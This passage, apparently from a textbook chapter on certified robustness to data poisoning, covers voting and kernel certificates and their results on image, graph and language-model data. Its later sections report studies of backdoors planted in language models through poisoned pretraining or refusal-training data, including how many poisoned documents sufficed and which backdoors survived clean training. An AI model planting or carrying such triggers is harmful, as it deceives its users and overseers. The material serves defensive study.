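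The average number of replacements needed rose almost in proportion to K, while accuracy on clean data fell slightly. With large K, the learner still classified around 80% of the test images correctly when the adversary could replace 100 training examples, or 0.17% of the training set, for each test image. Its adversarial loss was about 20%, and the share of changeable predictions was no higher. Deletion was a much weaker attack, as in the loan example.

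Gao and colleagues also proved that the average number of replacements needed equals the sum of the accuracies under attack at budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on. If accuracy is 90% without an attack, 60% with one replacement, 20% with two and zero with three, the average is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.7. Two learners with the same average can therefore differ greatly at a particular budget. If an attack needs 100 replacements on half of one learner's test points and none on the rest, but 50 on every test point of another, both learners average 50, yet with a budget of ten their adversarial losses are 50% and 0.

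For other learners, Gao and colleagues had no efficient attack that was provably optimal, so they used a simple one that only adds examples. They compared logistic regression, three neural networks and nearest neighbours. The models with the lowest error on clean data were typically less robust, while nearest neighbours with large K was somewhat less accurate on clean data but more robust. Two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large weights, improved a network's clean accuracy but lowered its accuracy under attack.

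Gao and colleagues suggest that more complex models fit the training data more closely, which makes them easier to mislead at a particular point. But the experiment shows only that the networks were vulnerable to this attack. A model that did better may have been more stable, or the attack may have been less suited to it.

### Certified accuracy and the bracket around λ

We have to retrain a neural network to check even one altered training set, so we can usually only bound λ. It is at least the share of predictions that the best known attack changes, and at most the share without a sufficient certificate.

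Papers on certificates usually report certified accuracy, the share of test points where the prediction is both correct and certain to survive a given number of changes. The adversary cannot win on any of these points, so

adversarial loss ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

For a deterministic learner with exact certificates, the two sides are equal. The bound on adversarial loss also bounds λ, since λ is at most the adversarial loss, but also counting wrong certified predictions gives a tighter bound. If 80 of 100 predictions are correct and certified, and 2 are wrong and certified, the adversarial loss is at most 20% and λ is at most 18%.

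### Why one replacement costs two changes

We have measured budgets in replacements, but many experiments count insertions and deletions separately. Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the number of examples that are in only one of the two training sets. A replacement removes one example and adds another, so it counts as two changes. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers only four replacements.

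This convention fits their voting method, Deep Partition Aggregation, in which one replacement can alter two votes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) count changes to the links between nodes in a network the same way in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. Adding or removing a link counts as one change, and modifying one counts as two. A label flip usually counts as one change, since the example can stay in the same part.

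### Voting networks on image data

Levine and Feizi tested their method in 2020 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | In replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
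| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 224 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 254 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | none |

When the MNIST training set is split into 3,000 parts, each voter trains on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right on 93% of the test images. Hanneke and colleagues' bound of six times the voters' loss, proved for two labels, would exceed 100% at such error rates and so be no use. The bound has to hold even if the voters all fail on the same points, while here the correct digit usually gets the most votes.

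On CIFAR-10, each voter needs many more images. With 50 parts, the vote is wrong on 30% of test images even without an attack. When four training images are replaced, or 0.008% of the data, the certificates show only that its adversarial loss is at most 50%. Splitting the data into more parts lowers the accuracy so much that the median certificate also shrinks.

The results are much better if the adversary can only flip labels, because all voters can then share the unlabelled images. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 flips.

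Splitting the data can also fail when there are too few labels. Gosch and colleagues studied Cora-ML, a network of linked documents in seven classes. Splitting its labels into 281 parts left an average of four labelled documents in each, fewer than one per class. Accuracy fell from 79% without splitting to about 40% with only 80 parts. To fix this, they let each voter generate extra labels and links from its own part, which keeps the parts separate and so preserves the certificates.

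### Exact certificates for very wide networks

In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues published label-flip certificates that improve on the vote margin but require knowing how many flips each voter can withstand. They calculated this number using the fact that training a very wide neural network is equivalent to using a kernel method, which predicts from the similarities between the test point and the training points.

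In the simplest case, the labels are +1 and −1, and the prediction is the sign of

y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … + yₙQₙ

where yᵢ is the label of training example i and Qᵢ is its similarity to the test point. With enough regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model from fitting its data too closely, these weights do not depend on the labels. Flipping a label therefore only reverses the sign of one term, and the fewest flips that change the prediction come from reversing the largest supporting terms first. If the terms are 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, their sum is 9. Reversing one 3 lowers it to 3, and reversing the other lowers it to −3. The prediction survives one flip but not two.

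This resembles the nearest-neighbour count, except that every training example votes and the votes have different weights.

With the exact counts, fewer parts sometimes gave larger certificates:

| Data | Few parts | Median flips withstood | Many parts | Median flips withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

These medians cover only correctly classified images, so they are not directly comparable with those of Levine and Feizi. Splitting the data into more parts increased the certificates under weak regularisation, as we would expect for fragile voters, but reduced them under strong regularisation, where each voter already averages over many labels.

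Mohgaonkar and colleagues then trained single models on all the data. Across several data sets and model types, these had significantly higher certified accuracy than a vote of models of the same type. On CIFAR-10, some of the single model's predictions were certain to survive up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas a margin certificate from 1,000 parts can never exceed 500 flips.

Similarly, in the coin game, a vote over parts of 15 tosses was easier to change than a majority vote over all the tosses. Voting over parts helps a learner that a few false examples can ruin, such as the smallest-positive learner, but it can weaken a learner that already gives each example little influence.

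The certificates cover only label flips, and they are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A finite network's outputs differ from an infinite one's, though the difference shrinks as the network gets wider. A prediction near a tie could therefore change with fewer flips than the certificate allows.

### Stability and validity of generated text

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. There are usually many acceptable answers to a prompt, so a changed answer is not necessarily a bad one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish two properties:

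- **Stability**: no change to the training data within the budget alters any token of the output.
- **Validity**: no change within the budget makes the model produce a specified harmful output.

Their method trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and lets them vote on each token. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of the answer to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets nine votes, "I" gets six, "Unfortunately" gets three and "Sure" gets two. If an adversary switches two models from "Sorry" to "I", then "I" wins by eight votes to seven. So the first word is guaranteed to stay the same only if the adversary changes no more than one vote.

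Making "Sure" win takes more changes. After four, it has six votes, but "Sorry" and "I" still have at least eleven between them, so one of them has at least six. If ties go against "Sure", it needs a fifth change to win. The vote therefore has a stability certificate of one change and a validity certificate of four.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so the certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens. Every model must vote on a token before any can continue, which makes generation slow. The models can instead generate whole phrases and vote on those, but small differences in wording then split the vote and weaken the certificates.

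Ghitu and Wicker first tested validity on a model that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and adapted a model with one billion parameters to each part. They counted every valid call other than the chosen one as harmful, so validity in this test is close to stability. For the median test case, an adversary would have to make at least 249 insertions or deletions (0.5% of the data), equivalent to 125 replacements, to cause a different valid call.

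The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without this training. The certificates apply to the chosen call whether or not it is correct. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Adapting only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes. With enough processors to run all the models at once, the response time would return to about 0.3 seconds.

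The second test used data on which of two answers people prefer. Developers use such data to make models helpful and harmless. This test used only 20 parts. The table shows how often the first token was certain to stay the same, and the average number of tokens each guarantee covered.

| Model | First token stable, 1 change | First token stable, 9 changes | Stable tokens, 1 change | Stable tokens, 9 changes | Valid tokens, 1 change | Valid tokens, 9 changes |
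|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 95% | 46% | 6.14 | 0.50 | 20.78 | 9.21 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86% | 10% | 5.75 | 0.25 | 20.49 | 8.19 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 92% | 23% | 6.30 | 0.45 | 25.43 | 8.56 |

With just one insertion or deletion, the stability guarantees cover only about six tokens, which is less than a sentence, while the validity guarantees cover three to four times as many. With nine changes, the validity guarantees still cover eight or nine tokens, but the stability guarantees cover less than one on average.

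Ghitu and Wicker also report that more than 90% of first tokens remain valid at nine changes, but that figure is for an adversary who must use the same altered data set against 100 prompts at once. In the targeted poisoning game, the adversary can choose different changes for each target. The certificates for single prompts cover that case, and they guarantee valid first tokens on only 26% to 55% of prompts.

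The vote may withstand far more changes than the guarantees cover. Ghitu and Wicker ran an existing attack that alters 10% of the preference data. It succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models, but less than 6% of the time against the 20-model vote. No guarantee from 20 parts could cover that many changes, since ten changes are enough to control half of the voters. A stronger attack might succeed more often.

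### Counts and fractions

The theorems for Stable Partition and Vote and for the weighted random choice state the adversary's budget as a fraction η of the data, while most certificates give a number of examples. The two are equivalent for a single training set, but they lead to different expectations about larger ones. The number of replacements needed to change a typical prediction grows differently for different learners:

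| Learner and task | Replacements needed as the sample size n grows |
|---|---|
| Smallest-positive learner, target below the cutoff | One |
| Nearest neighbours with a fixed K | At most (K + 1)/2 |
| Majority vote on a fair coin | Order √n |
| Cutoff with the fewest errors, uniform scores | Proportional to n |

A fixed fraction is a natural measure of difficulty only in the last row. In the first two rows, a larger training set gives no extra protection against an adversary who can alter a fixed number of examples.

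Language model pretraining seems closer to the first two rows, at least for one kind of attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied *backdoors*, unwanted behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. The altered training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger.

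The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. It failed with 100 documents. Success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, in smaller experiments on a different backdoor and in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on selected examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

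Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean data. Another plausible reason is that the trigger never occurs in clean text, so more clean text adds no evidence about how to respond to it. A prompt with the trigger resembles the rare points in the lower bound of Hanneke and colleagues in that the adversary controls all the relevant examples.

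Such experiments do not measure λ, because a random test prompt almost never contains the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of outputs on prompts without the trigger, and their average benchmark scores stayed within one percentage point of a clean model's. A low error rate and stable answers on ordinary prompts would therefore not rule out a backdoor. In that study, one of the two poisoning designs tested, applied to 0.1% of the pretraining data, created backdoors that survived later clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

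The figure of 250 is not a general constant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant and that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading systems, so the result does not show that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures poisoning as a share of tokens, and the scaling exponents in its theory differ between regimes.

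Fractions can also be ambiguous because they depend on what we divide by. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), altering 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests was enough for a backdoor to work more than 90% of the time. These examples made up 4,500 of the 24,500 in the training set, so the attack used 90 examples, or 0.37% of the total. At a poisoning level of 0.5%, later preference training on clean data deactivated the backdoor.

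The unit of a count should also match what the adversary alters. Many web pages never reach a training set, so *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) converts the 250 documents into the much larger number of pages an attacker would have to alter. A budget is clearest when reported with the count, the unit and the size of the training set, so that readers can work out the fraction.

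### Unchanged predictions and correct predictions

The certificates in these experiments do not guarantee that a prediction is correct. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that labels everything negative. Under Gao and colleagues' definition, this learner can certify all its predictions against any budget, and its certified accuracy is the share of points that are truly negative.

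Their own method, described earlier, does guarantee correctness. They call such a learner robustly reliable. With each prediction, it outputs the budget up to which the guarantee holds. The all-negative learner cannot give this guarantee for any prediction unless the all-negative function is the only one in the class.

We can find the budget for a prediction by comparing the best functions for each label the test point could receive. Suppose a cutoff of 0.5 fits the lender's file of 1,000 records perfectly, and 30 records lie between 0.5 and an applicant's score of 0.53. Any cutoff that rejects this applicant makes at least 30 errors on the file. The true cutoff errs only on altered records, so if the adversary altered at most 29, the true cutoff must accept the applicant, and the approval is correct.

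A certificate that the decision will not change covers only 14 replacements here, because 15 could produce a tie between accepting and rejecting. The correctness guarantee covers about twice as many because it assumes the original records followed a single cutoff, which rules out many possible original files.

The guarantee is weaker without that assumption. Balcan and colleagues extend their method to noisy labels, where the adversary can cause an error only on points that every low-error function in the class also gets wrong.

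The guarantee is also of little use if the hypothesis class is too flexible. Suppose the class contains every function that a large neural network could represent, and the network can fit any labels on its training data and one more point. Then for any new point, some functions fit all the training data and label the point 0, while others fit the data equally well and label the point 1. No prediction on a new point can therefore be guaranteed correct, even if nobody has altered the data. A vote of such networks can still certify that its prediction will not change.
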